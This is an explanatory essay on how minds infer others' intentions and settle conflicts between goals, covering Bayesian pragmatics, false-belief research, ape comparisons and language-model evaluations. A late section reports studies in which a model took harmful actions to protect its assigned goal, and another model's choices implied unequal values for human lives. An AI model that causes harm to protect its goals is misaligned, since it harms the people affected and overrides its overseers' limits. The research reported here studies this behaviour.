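The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose a guest leaves the table, and the host thinks the guest is twice as likely to want the bathroom as to want more bread. The guest then turns towards the kitchen. Someone who wanted bread would go that way nine times in ten, and someone who wanted the bathroom would do so by mistake one time in ten. The results are 0.9 × 1/3 for bread and 0.1 × 2/3 for the bathroom, which rescale to a probability of 9/11, or about 82 per cent, that the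 guest wants bread.

In 2009 the psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people animations of a figure moving around obstacles and asked which of several objects it was heading for. A program that used inverse planning gave answers very close to the participants'.

### Three faces

The rational speech act model applies inverse planning to words. Goodman and Frank illustrate it with pictures of three faces. One has glasses, one has glasses and a hat, and one has neither. The speaker can say only "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat", and says the first. The listener has to work out which face is the friend's.

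The model begins with a literal listener, who knows only what the words mean. "Glasses" is true of two faces, so this listener gives each a probability of 1/2. "Hat" is true of only one face, so the listener would give that face a probability of 1.

Next comes a speaker who wants the literal listener to pick the right face. The speaker prefers whichever sentence would give that face the higher probability:

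P(sentence | face) ∝ P(face | sentence, for a literal listener)^α

The number α measures how reliably the speaker chooses the more informative sentence. With α = 1, the probabilities are as follows.

| Friend's face | Score for "glasses" | Score for "hat" | Probability that the speaker says "glasses" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses only | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Glasses and hat | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |

The real listener then reasons backwards from the speaker's choice. A speaker whose friend wore only glasses would always say "glasses", while one whose friend also wore a hat would say it a third of the time. If the two faces were equally likely to begin with, the face with only glasses now has a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 3/4.

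This answer assumes that the speaker knows who the friend is, wants to be helpful, finds both sentences equally easy to say and has no others to choose from. If α is 2, the probability rises to 5/6. With the original α, it falls to 1/2 if the listener already thought the friend three times as likely to be the one in the hat. It also falls to 1/2 if the speaker could just as easily have said "glasses but no hat", because that would have identified the first face more clearly.

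People's judgements fit the model well in simple games. In one experiment, participants divided 100 dollars between the possible answers, and their average bets closely matched the model's predictions. But in games that required another layer of "I think that you think", participants mostly did no better than chance, although a later study found deeper reasoning in about 15 per cent of its participants. Speakers also tend to say more than they need to, such as "glasses and no hat", so the model describes what listeners assume about speakers better than it describes what speakers actually say.

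The model also helps explain an odd result with children. In one study, most five-year-olds accepted the sentence "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all three horses had jumped. Yet three-year-olds show signs of making the right inference in games like the one with the faces. Perhaps the five-year-olds could reason about the speaker but didn't think of "all" as something the speaker might have said.

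To understand exaggeration, a listener has to consider a wider range of goals the speaker might have. The lecture *Rational speech acts* (2020) gives the example "It took a million years to get a table". A listener who considered only how long the wait lasted would be baffled, but one who also considers that the speaker may want to express annoyance will understand the sentence. The friend with the wine can reason in a similar way. Hardly any host wants a driver to drink, and a host who expects the friend to know this doesn't need to add "except the driver".

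None of this shows whether listeners use a general capacity or a specialised tool. The calculation works for any subject, which fits the general view. But the listener first has to think of the speaker as someone with goals and beliefs, and a specialised mechanism might make that possible.

### A special mechanism or ordinary abilities

The psychologist Alan Leslie proposed such a mechanism in the 1980s. To understand that Sally thinks a marble is in her basket, a child has to entertain the thought "the marble is in the basket" without accepting it as true. Leslie argued that pretend play, such as treating a banana as a telephone, needs the same ability, which appears in the second year of life. Leslie and Frith explained in reply to a critic that his proposal covered only one part of how theory of mind develops. Leslie did not claim that everything children know about minds is inborn.

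Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson proposed a further module for understanding speech, because a sentence has far more possible meanings than an ordinary action has possible purposes. The guest who leaves the table has only a few plausible destinations, but "I may have to leave early" could be an apology, a complaint or a plea for a lift. They thought listeners therefore need a special procedure, which is to search for a relevant interpretation. Sperber also used this search to explain the card task. The three-faces model avoids the difficulty by starting the listener with a short list of meanings, but it doesn't explain where that list comes from in real conversation.

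Other psychologists explain theory of mind by general-purpose abilities. Some think that children learn about minds much as scientists learn about the world, by revising their ideas when their predictions fail. Others emphasise language, because children hear people talk about what they think and want, and because sentences such as "she thinks it's in the basket" give them a way to represent a false belief. A third group emphasises executive control, since a child who knows where the marble is has to set that knowledge aside to answer correctly. Even adults find this hard. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describe an experiment in which adults predicted where a mistaken character would look for an object. Those who knew the true location gave it too high a probability.

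### Sally and Anne

The best-known evidence for a separate mechanism comes from autism. In *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985) tested 20 autistic children, 14 children with Down's syndrome and 27 typically developing children aged about three to five. Each child watched a doll called Sally put a marble in her basket and leave. Another doll, Anne, then moved the marble to her own box. When Sally came back, the experimenter asked the child where Sally would look for the marble.

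The right answer is the basket, because Sally does not know that the marble has moved. Twenty-three of the 27 typical children (85 per cent) and 12 of the 14 with Down's syndrome (86 per cent) got this right in both trials. Only 4 of the 20 autistic children (20 per cent) did. Yet the autistic children had an average mental age of over nine on a non-verbal test, compared with just under six for the children with Down's syndrome. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that the autistic children had a specific deficit, largely independent of general intelligence.

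The study ruled out some simpler explanations. Every child could say where the marble really was and where it had been at the beginning. The second answer meant pointing away from the marble, so the autistic children were not just unable to resist pointing at it. A small vocabulary doesn't explain the difference between the groups either, because the autistic children scored higher than those with Down's syndrome on a vocabulary test. But a test of single words does not measure how well a child can follow a story or a complicated question.

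Baron-Cohen then studied autistic children who could pass this kind of test. *The autistic child's theory of mind* reports that they had severe difficulty with the next level, working out what one person thinks another person believes. He later described "mindblindness" as universal among autistic people.

That claim has not held up. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim*, point out that many autistic children and adults pass these tests, and that children with language impairments, cerebral palsy, deafness or blindness are also more likely to fail them. They cite several studies that found no significant difference between autistic and other children on the Sally and Anne test or its harder successor. In a related test, children arranged pictures into a story about someone's intentions. The original study found a gap of about 1.7 standard deviations between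 autistic and typical children, but the average gap in replications was 0.04. Gernsbacher and Yergeau also argue that the claim harms autistic people.

Some of the difficulty may come from a mismatch between people. *Beyond the Core-Deficit Hypothesis in Developmental Disorders* cites evidence that autistic people's apparent deficit may apply only to understanding people who are not autistic. Inverse planning would predict something like this, because observers who assume that others pursue goals as they would themselves will misread people who act differently. Autistic and non-autistic people can therefore misread each other.

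A specialised mechanism could exist even if autism leaves it intact. The influence of children's experience is a better reason to doubt that it is wholly inborn. Deaf children with hearing parents often learn sign language late and tend to pass false-belief tests late, while those with signing parents pass at about the usual age. *Understanding others’ preferences* describes repeated findings that children in Samoa do not attribute false beliefs to others until adolescence, though one study had a different result. Some researchers connect this to a local norm against speculating about what other people think. If they are right, the tests may measure children's willingness to guess as well as their ability.

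Adults seem to rely less on language. Rosemary Varley's patient with severe language loss could still work out what someone falsely believed. In 2003 Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher found a region towards the back of the brain that responded more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about out-of-date photographs, which require similar logic but no thought about minds. Like the region for reading words, this region could have become specialised through learning. Language may help people develop the ability to reason about beliefs, even if they can later do so without it.

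### Children and apes

Comparing species is another way to test whether intelligence is general or specialised. If humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes, young children should outdo the apes by a similar margin on every kind of problem. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) with 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each took three to five hours of tests. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what a person was trying and failing to do.

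On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68 per cent, and the orangutans 59 per cent. Chimpanzees were better than the children at adding quantities and using the stick. But on the social tests the children averaged about 74 per cent, while the two ape species scored between 33 and 36 per cent.

Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that studies like this compare upbringings as well as species. The children had grown up with European ways of interacting, while the apes lived in captivity without them. The physical tests partly answer this objection, because an animal that was merely confused by the testing should have done badly on those too. But years of watching adults point would help a child to follow an experimenter's gestures and not to count, so experience could have produced at least part of the gap.

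Apes may also understand more than these scores suggest. In a later experiment, bonobos pointed to hidden food more often when their human partner had not seen where it was. Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, replies that the bonobos had already learned in training that a partner who saw the food would hand it over without pointing from them. They could have learned when they needed to point to get food without thinking about what anyone knew.

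The social gap, if real, could be a specialised advantage in infancy that leads to a very broad one later. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that early social skills let children absorb knowledge from the people around them, including language and mathematics, and so develop many other abilities. The gap therefore wouldn't show that adult intelligence is a bundle of separate tools.

### Whether people who do well on IQ tests read minds better

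If people read minds mostly by general reasoning, those who do it well should also tend to do well on other mental tests. The most popular test for adults is Reading the Mind in the Eyes, in which people look at photographs of eyes and choose one of four words for what the person is thinking or feeling. Baker, Peterson and colleagues (2014), in *Eyes and IQ*, combined 77 results from 3,583 people and found a correlation of 0.24 with intelligence, much the same for verbal and non-verbal intelligence tests. That is about half the average correlation between ordinary mental tests, and it means intelligence would account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in Eyes scores.

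The correlation of 0.24 between scores on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test and IQ is low partly because the Eyes test is imprecise. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* reports that the test's internal consistency, a measure of how well its questions agree with each other, was below the usual standard of 0.70 in more than half of 132 studies. If the test's reliability is 0.6 and that of an IQ test is 0.9, the correlation without measurement error would be 0.24 / √(0.6 × 0.9), or about 0.33. It is also unclear what the test measures. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025) examined nine large sets of scores, and neither of the patterns suggested by theory fitted any of them well.

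Other tests give mixed results. In typical adults, skill at explaining why story characters say things they don't mean correlates at about 0.2 with intelligence. Rajkumar, Yovan and colleagues (2008), in *Can only intelligent children do mind reading*, found no significant relationship between mind reading and general intelligence among 105 children aged 8 to 11. But one of their two tests was a false-belief task of a kind that most children pass by five or six, so scores on it would vary little among these older children.

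If a single module handled reading minds, the tests for it should correlate strongly with one another. They often don't, although their weak link with intelligence seems to favour a separate module. Gernsbacher and Yergeau put the average correlation between the eyes test and the story test at 0.089. If the two tests share only general intelligence, Spearman's model predicts a correlation of about 0.24 × 0.2, or 0.05, which is within the margin of error of 0.089. These results can therefore be explained without a special ability. Baker and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of their own that gives 0.29 for the eyes test with story-based tests, which would allow for one. Navarro Garcia and Conway (2021), in *Weak Psychometric Properties in Theory of Mind Tasks*, support the lower figure, since they found that theory-of-mind tasks did not form a coherent ability and largely overlapped with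 other cognitive tasks.

Findings on emotional intelligence are more consistent, at least for tests that set problems about emotions instead of asking people to rate themselves. Baker and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.22 between emotional intelligence and general mental ability. In 2014 Carolyn MacCann and colleagues gave nearly 700 students a set of these problems along with tests of reasoning, knowledge and other abilities. The results fitted a model in which emotional intelligence is one of the broad abilities under the general factor, like verbal knowledge. Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren (2019), in *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion with different tests and 830 people. On this evidence, understanding emotions is partly distinct from other abilities but related to them. However, few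 questions about feelings have provably correct answers, so test-makers often score people by how well they agree with experts or with the majority.

### Testing language models

Language models provide a new kind of evidence because nobody built a theory-of-mind module into them. In an early study, the psychologist Michal Kosinski had a research assistant, who did not know what he expected to find, write 40 new false-belief tasks. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, solved about as many as six-year-old children do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). James Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 did at least as well as adults at understanding false beliefs, irony and hints, such as a remark about a stuffy room meant as a request to open the window. It did worse at recognising tactless remarks, apparently because it tended not to commit to an answer about what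 the speaker knew.

Those successes were fragile. In one standard task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, so she will think it contains chocolate. The psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she would expect chocolate.

Results in 2026 are similar, although the tests have become harder. According to the 2026 workshop proceedings, models often match or beat people on the classic tasks but can fail when the format changes. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) warns that neatly structured tasks may make models' social reasoning look more robust than it is. Newer benchmarks therefore include a wider range of tasks. *CogToM* (2026), for example, has seven kinds of task for non-literal language alone, and others in which the model must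 trace a misunderstanding to someone's false belief.

Several recent experiments suggest that models are better at recognising what someone believes than at using that to predict or judge the person's behaviour. Yuling Gu and colleagues (2024) wrote short stories, including one in which a shopper picks up a sealed tin of mouldy crisps. OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly always said correctly that the shopper did not know about the mould. But it correctly predicted whether such characters would pay or complain only about half the time, and it usually misjudged whether their behaviour was reasonable.

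Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) compared planning with mind-reading. People and o1-preview, a model OpenAI had trained for step-by-step reasoning, had to persuade someone to choose a particular option by revealing some facts and not others. The model did better when it was told what the person wanted and knew, but people did better by 11 percentage points when this had to be found out by asking. The bundle view would predict a result like this, since the model could plan well but did not reliably seek the social information its plan required.

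Ambiguous instructions produce a similar gap. Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) gave models problems with one essential fact missing and asked them which question would supply it. The best models did well with school mathematics but chose correctly only 40 to 50 per cent of the time in logic and planning, even on problems they could solve when given all the facts. Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) removed details from descriptions of software faults and gave them to models that write code. The models had trouble telling complete descriptions from incomplete ones, but when they did ask a simulated user for the missing details, they could use the answers, and their repairs succeeded much more often. All these experiments used models that are now at least a year old, so the size of the gaps has probably changed.

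### Inference or familiar patterns

The failure of models on Ullman's transparent bag task suggests how they may pass the ordinary test. A model trained on thousands of stories about mistaken characters could learn that the answer is usually the old location or the misleading label, and so pass without representing anybody's beliefs. Kosinski's newly written tasks don't rule this out, because they still followed a familiar plot.

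A system can learn to track what others believe, to some extent, from patterns in language. In 2023 Sean Trott and colleagues found that GPT-3's predictions about where a character would look for an object changed depending on whether the character had seen it move. The effect was smaller than in people, although GPT-3 had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. So even if people develop theory of mind partly through exposure to language, they apparently rely on something else as well.

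Looking inside a model is more informative than changing the questions. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues (2025) traced how a version of Meta's Llama model answered questions about what characters in short stories believed. The model attached internal labels to each character, object and state, and linked the ones that belonged together. When asked a question, it used the labels to retrieve the right state. If the story said that one character could see what another was doing, the model updated the first character's information. The researchers could change the answers in predictable ways by changing the labels. This suggests that, at least for simple stories, the model does more than recall a memorised plot. The mechanisms that attach labels and look things up would be useful for keeping track of almost anything.

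Another 2025 study, by Yuheng Wu and colleagues, found that a model's performance on false-belief tasks depended on a very small set of its adjustable numbers. Disturbing those numbers also damaged the model's general understanding of language and its ability to keep track of position in a text. Reasoning about beliefs in these models therefore seems to share machinery with other tasks instead of having its own.

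A model can have such a mechanism and still fall back on a familiar pattern when the story resembles one it has often seen. People do this too, like the adults who let their own knowledge affect their predictions. So Ullman's result is good evidence that GPT-3.5 was unreliable, but poor evidence that no language model can infer beliefs.

### A missing tool or a by-product

If understanding what speakers mean requires a specialised tool, making an AI system better at mathematics or planning will not stop it from misunderstanding people, and its developers will have to test for that understanding separately. If the understanding is a by-product of general inference, the system should misunderstand people less often as its inference improves, without special effort.

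The history of language models mostly fits the by-product account. Models became much better at false-belief tasks and understanding hints as they improved at nearly everything else, and the mechanisms researchers have found in them are not specific to reasoning about minds. But social and general abilities do not always improve equally, as o1-preview's planning showed.

Whether a language model does what a user wants also depends on targeted training. In 2022 OpenAI researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained to follow instructions to those of GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger but had only learned to predict text. Given a request, GPT-3 might continue with similar requests, because such a text could plausibly go on that way. It may still have had the information to work out what the user wanted, but a system can understand a request perfectly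 without acting on it, and learning to predict text did not train GPT-3 to do what users asked.

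## How minds choose between conflicting goals

Someone who knows what people want must still decide what to do when two wants conflict. The friend with the wine has an easy choice between keeping a guest's glass full and getting that guest home safely. Psychologists, economists and engineers have described several methods for harder cases, but each depends on a judgement that the method cannot supply.

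### Four ways to settle a conflict

Suppose a dam operator has to decide how much water to hold back before a storm. Holding back more keeps the reservoir full for the summer but makes a flood in the town below more likely. Action A scores 10 out of 10 for water level but only 2 for the town's safety. Action B scores 7 for water level and 9 for safety.

One method is a weighted sum. The operator gives water level a weight *w* between 0 and 1, gives safety the remainder, and picks the action with the higher total:

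A = 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 8*w*

B = 7*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 2*w*

A scores higher than B only if *w* is above 0.7. If *w* is 0.6, the operator should choose B, which scores 7.8 against 6.8 for A. Raising *w* to 0.8 makes A the better choice, by 8.4 to 7.4. A perfect forecast and unlimited computing power would make the scores more accurate but would not determine the weight. The weight is also meaningful only for a given choice of units. If the operator marked safety out of 20, doubling the safety scores to 4 and 18, A would score higher only if *w* were above 0.82.

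Strict priority avoids weights by ranking the goals and using the lower one only to break ties. If safety comes first, the operator chooses B. But this rule requires the operator to give up any amount of water for the slightest gain in safety. Exact ties are rare, so the second goal would hardly ever affect the choice.

With hard limits, the operator rules out every action that falls below some minimum and then picks the best of the rest. This can lead to choices that no weighted sum would make. Suppose a third action, C, scores 8 for water and 6 for safety. An operator who requires at least 5 for safety and then maximises water will choose C. A weighted sum would never choose C, because at a weight of 0.7, A and B both total 7.6 and C totals 7.4, and at any other weight the better of A and B beats C by more. The operator still has to decide where to set the limit and what to do if no action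 meets it.

The economist Herbert Simon proposed in the 1950s that people often settle for an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. They set an acceptable level for each goal and take the first action that reaches all of them. If the operator wants at least 6 on both goals, B and C both pass, so the operator picks whichever comes to mind first. This saves a lot of searching, but people still need acceptable levels and an order in which to consider the options. Simon thought people raise their levels when good options are easy to find and lower them when they aren't.

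### Three skills in one decision

The operator needs at least three skills. One is calculating the best action once the weights are fixed, which almost every definition of intelligence includes.

Noticing a conflict between goals takes knowledge and imagination. An operator who does not know about a campsite below the dam could do the arithmetic perfectly and still drown people. Almost anything might turn out to matter, so noticing conflicts seems to be part of intelligence too. Fodor raised the same difficulty about forming beliefs. But a system could be much better at calculating than at noticing conflicts.

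Researchers disagree about whether setting the weights is part of intelligence. As with the host's choice of wine, better forecasts can determine the weights only if both goals are means to something else. The question doesn't arise in Legg and Hutter's formula, which starts from a single reward and so has no conflict between goals to settle. Pinker counts settling such conflicts as part of intelligence, and the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a truly general intelligence could reflect on its goals.

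### Competing modules or a single scale of value

The bundle view suggests that conflicts between goals are contests between parts of the mind. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky describes a child playing with blocks. One part of the child's mind, Builder, works to stack them, and another, Wrecker, works to knock them down. Both belong to a larger part called Play, which competes with others such as Eat and Sleep. The longer Builder and Wrecker conflict, the weaker Play becomes against its rivals, until the child leaves the blocks and goes to eat. This settles the conflict without comparing the value of the goals. It would work poorly for running a dam, because a deadlock between supplying water and keeping people safe would give control to some third goal.

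Other models add an arbiter. In 1999 Peter Redgrave, Tony Prescott and Kevin Gurney proposed that the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, do this job. Each system that could control the body sends them a signal that is stronger the more urgent its action is. The basal ganglia normally hold every system back and release the one with the strongest signal. This arrangement also needs fewer connections. Twenty systems that each inhibited all the others would need 20 × 19 = 380, but with a central switch they need only 40, one in and one out for each.

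The arbiter can be this simple only because the urgency signals are already on a common scale. Whatever makes the fear signal stronger than the thirst signal in effect determines how much weight each goal gets.

The alternative is a single system that values every option. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad offered monkeys different amounts of two juices. Some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, responded to the value of the chosen juice, whichever type it was. Imaging studies have found similar signals in people choosing between snacks or sums of money. Many researchers think these signals are a "common currency" that lets the brain compare different goods. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv objected in 2021 that the evidence has other explanations, and that animals could learn directly what to do without calculating values. Even if the currency exists,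 finding it would show where the brain compares goals but not how each goal gets its value.

### Patients who reason well and decide badly

If choosing between goals is separate from other kinds of reasoning, brain damage should sometimes harm one and spare the other. E.V.R., the accountant whose life fell apart after frontal lobe surgery, is the best-known case. When Jeffrey Saver and the neurologist Antonio Damasio tested him in 1991, he could think of ways to handle awkward social situations, and predict what would happen if he tried them, as well as healthy people could.

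Damasio offered another patient with similar damage two dates for his next appointment. The man spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each date, including his other engagements and the likely weather. When Damasio suggested the second date, the patient agreed at once. He apparently had no sense that the choice didn't merit half an hour of thought.

Damasio argues that bodily feelings learned from past outcomes mark some options as good and others as bad, which leaves fewer to think about. Emotion would then supply something like the weights. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the idea in 1994 with four decks of cards. Each card from two of the decks won $100, but occasional penalties left the player $250 worse off after ten cards. The other decks paid only $50 a card but left the player $250 better off. Most healthy people moved to the better decks, while the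 patients kept going back to the bad ones. In a later study, healthy players began to sweat slightly when about to choose from a bad deck, and started avoiding those decks, before they could explain why. The patients never developed this sweating response.

Later studies have weakened both results. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned players more carefully and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better, so choosing well may not require unconscious feelings. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) pointed out that the bad decks begin with a run of wins, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When they rearranged the cards so that losses came sooner, the patients did as well as healthy people. Perhaps the patients could weigh gains against losses but had trouble changing their minds.

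A simpler experiment, published in 2007, is better evidence of a problem with valuing because its choices involved no risk and nothing to learn. Fellows and Farah asked people which of two foods, colours or famous people they preferred. Patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes contradicted themselves more often than healthy people or patients with other frontal damage. For example, they might prefer apples to pears, pears to grapes and grapes to apples.

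The three patients who did badly at errands despite high IQ scores seem to have had a different problem. Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess, the psychologists who studied them, also asked them to divide fifteen minutes among six simple jobs. The patients could do each job but spent too long on some and neglected others. Shallice and Burgess thought the patients formed intentions normally but failed to recall them at the right moment. If so, they neglected jobs because they had stopped noticing that those jobs were waiting, not because they had misjudged how much the jobs mattered.

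In 1995, John Duncan and colleagues questioned whether the intelligence of such patients is intact. Standard IQ tests rely partly on knowledge people acquired before their injury. Some patients with frontal lobe damage who scored high on those tests scored at least 20 points lower on tests of fluid intelligence. Lower fluid intelligence explains some of the patients' failures, but the hotel test in Roca and Duncan's later study showed that it does not explain their trouble dividing time between jobs. The cases therefore support some separation between calculating, noticing and valuing, though less than the early reports suggested.

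### Whether reason can choose ends

Philosophers have disagreed about the third skill for much longer. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason discovers only truths, either about ideas, as in mathematics, or about facts, such as what causes what. He also argued that knowing a truth is not enough to make anyone act. An operator who knows that action B protects the town will choose it for that reason only if they care about the town. Reason can therefore correct a desire only when the desire rests on a false belief or the chosen means will not work. Hume accepted that someone who preferred the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger would have made no mistake in reasoning. On this view, an operator who gives water a weight of 0.9 because of a false report that the town is empty has made a mistake, while one who does so knowing that people are there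 is callous but has not reasoned badly.

Immanuel Kant held that rationality also requires some things of people regardless of what they want. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he imagines someone who needs money and considers borrowing it with a promise to repay that they know they can't keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises and the plan would not work. Kant concluded that no one can rationally will that everyone act this way, so the plan is wrong however much the person wants the money. A follower of Hume can ask why a cheat should care what would happen if everyone in need made false promises, when the cheat knows that most people keep theirs.

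Kant's principles work more like hard limits than like weights. They would forbid the operator to lie to the town about the danger. But every dam carries some risk, and the principles don't determine how much the town should bear for a full reservoir.

Both arguments are easiest to follow if people already know their ends. In "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962), Aurel Kolnai argued that people deliberate about ends as well as means, because they usually begin with several vague, competing ends. Henry Richardson described one way to do this in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). A person can make a vague end more specific, as long as it is still a version of the original and fits with the other things they value. "Keep the town safe" might become "never release more than the river channel can hold". "Store plenty of water" might become "store enough for the farms in a dry summer".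 If one action satisfies both, the operator no longer needs a weight.

But there may be several ways to make an end more specific that are equally consistent with what the person values. An operator who picks the version that allows a fuller reservoir may still be weighing one goal against another. Richardson's method doesn't refute Hume either. Bernard Williams, who developed Hume's account of reasons, accepted that ordinary reasoning includes working out what a vague desire involves.

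Richardson shows that intelligence can help set goals, since it takes knowledge and imagination to think of a better version of a goal and to see what it conflicts with. But unless something like Kant's argument succeeds, two excellent reasoners who start with different goals may still disagree.

### Written rules and the weights they leave open

Philosophers have not settled this question, but companies that build language models still have to write rules for their models to follow. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts that such rules fail to resolve. They took 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, paired them at random and had other models write requests that put the two values in conflict. In one request, a user with a board meeting in half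 an hour asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs.

Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model scored how far each answer favoured each value. Over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 requests produced large differences across most of the models.

Models from different companies might differ because their rules do. So Zhang and colleagues also checked five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's published rules, using three models as judges. On a random sample of requests, the judges found that all five answers broke the rules, or could not tell whether they did, 1.1 per cent of the time. On requests that divided the OpenAI models, this rose to 5.1 per cent. Some of these failures came from contradictions in the rules. The models were supposed to assume that users have good intentions and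 also to avoid helping anyone do harm, so when a request had both a plausible research use and a dangerous one, they could break a rule whether they helped or refused.

In other cases, the rules were too coarse to separate good answers from poor ones. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon from household items, every OpenAI model refused and the judges passed them all, though only some suggested safer forms of protection. The judges agreed with one another only moderately, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This makes the exact failure rates doubtful and suggests that the rules leave much to interpretation.

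Some conflicts can be resolved without weighing one goal against another. *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?* (2026) distinguishes clashes between values from contradictory instructions and from cases where a model's knowledge disagrees with a document it has just read. Ranking whose instructions take priority can settle many contradictory instructions, and better evidence can settle a disagreement about facts, but neither method determines how much honesty should count against kindness.

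### The weights inside a model

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, found that one model settles conflicts roughly as the dam operator does, with a weighted sum. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, compare 14 goals with one another and then 18 harms, which gave each goal a score for importance and each harm a score for severity. They then gave the model 252 conflicts in which it could save a goal only by causing one of the harms. On conflicts they had not used to fit the weights, a weighted combination of the two scores explained 56 per cent of the variation in how strongly the model favoured the harmful option. Importance alone explained 23 per cent and severity alone 30 per cent.

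The model's choices depended on how the conflict was presented. When the conflict appeared in a short story, the model chose harm 48 per cent of the time if it described its next action in a sentence, but 74 per cent if it had to issue a command to a software tool. When it had to find the facts for itself in a simulated mailbox, it chose harm 3 per cent of the time. In 84 per cent of the mailbox runs it neither did the harm nor refused, so the low figure mostly reflects a failure to reach a decision rather than restraint.

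Other models are also sensitive to wording. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) presented 82 models with a conflict between an individual's interest and a group's. The same option received 4.3 per cent of the choices under one wording and 68.8 per cent under another that was logically equivalent. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) found that ten models gave broad social values less priority, and personal values more, in concrete conflicts than in an abstract questionnaire. The weight a model gives a value in one setting may therefore not hold in another. This does not show that models have no values, since people also respond to wording and detail.

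There is some evidence of a shared scale inside the models. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, represented each value by a single pattern in a model's internal activity and used the difference between two patterns to predict which value would win. This worked fairly well even for pairs of values whose conflicts they had left out of the predictor's training. In 69 to 81 per cent of comparisons, depending on which of five models they tested, the predictor ranked a case where a given value won above one where it lost (chance is 50 per cent). It worked less well for conflicts between two protective values, so the scale does not seem to cover all conflicts equally.

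### Whether models have consistent preferences

Someone who always gives their goals the same weights will not prefer apples to pears, pears to grapes and grapes to apples. Researchers can therefore look for such cycles in a model's choices without knowing how it weighs its goals. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 imaginary outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model to choose between two outcomes by answering only "A" or "B". Cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and made up less than 1 per cent of the sampled triples in the largest models. More than 60 per cent of the time, the largest models answered open-ended questions with the outcome that ranked highest in their earlier choices.

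A model's preferences can be consistent and still be bad. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied an exchange rate of about ten American lives to one Japanese life, which no developer would have intended. According to a comment quoted in *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, Mazeika later said that letting models reason before they answered brought such rates much closer to one. The original figures may therefore describe quick answers better than reasoned ones.

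Forcing a model to choose can also make it appear to have a preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also let 24 models answer that two choices were equal or that it depends. When asked what they preferred in general, the models gave one of these answers at least 48 per cent of the time, and some did so every time.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a harder test. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A model should choose a more desirable version over an unrelated outcome at least as often as it chooses a less desirable version over that same outcome. On average, the models met this condition in only 59.5 per cent of the comparisons, although they ranked the seven versions correctly about 97 per cent of the time when comparing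 them directly.

The test is strict, because one reversed answer out of twenty can spoil a whole series, and the models' choices did mostly move in the right direction. Without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored lower than its smaller Mini version, at 41 per cent against 54. Reasoning raised those scores to 59 and 74 per cent, and it also helped most of the other models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without it.

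In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made the choices more realistic by requiring 20 models to carry out whichever task they picked. More capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and cycle rate. Some weaker models tended to pick the first option, or the second, regardless of content, which produces cycles. Without the six models most biased in this way, the correlation was −0.60, but the rank correlation fell to −0.43, which could be due to chance. Greater ability probably makes choices more consistent, but part of the trend comes from weak models whose choices hardly depend on the options' content.

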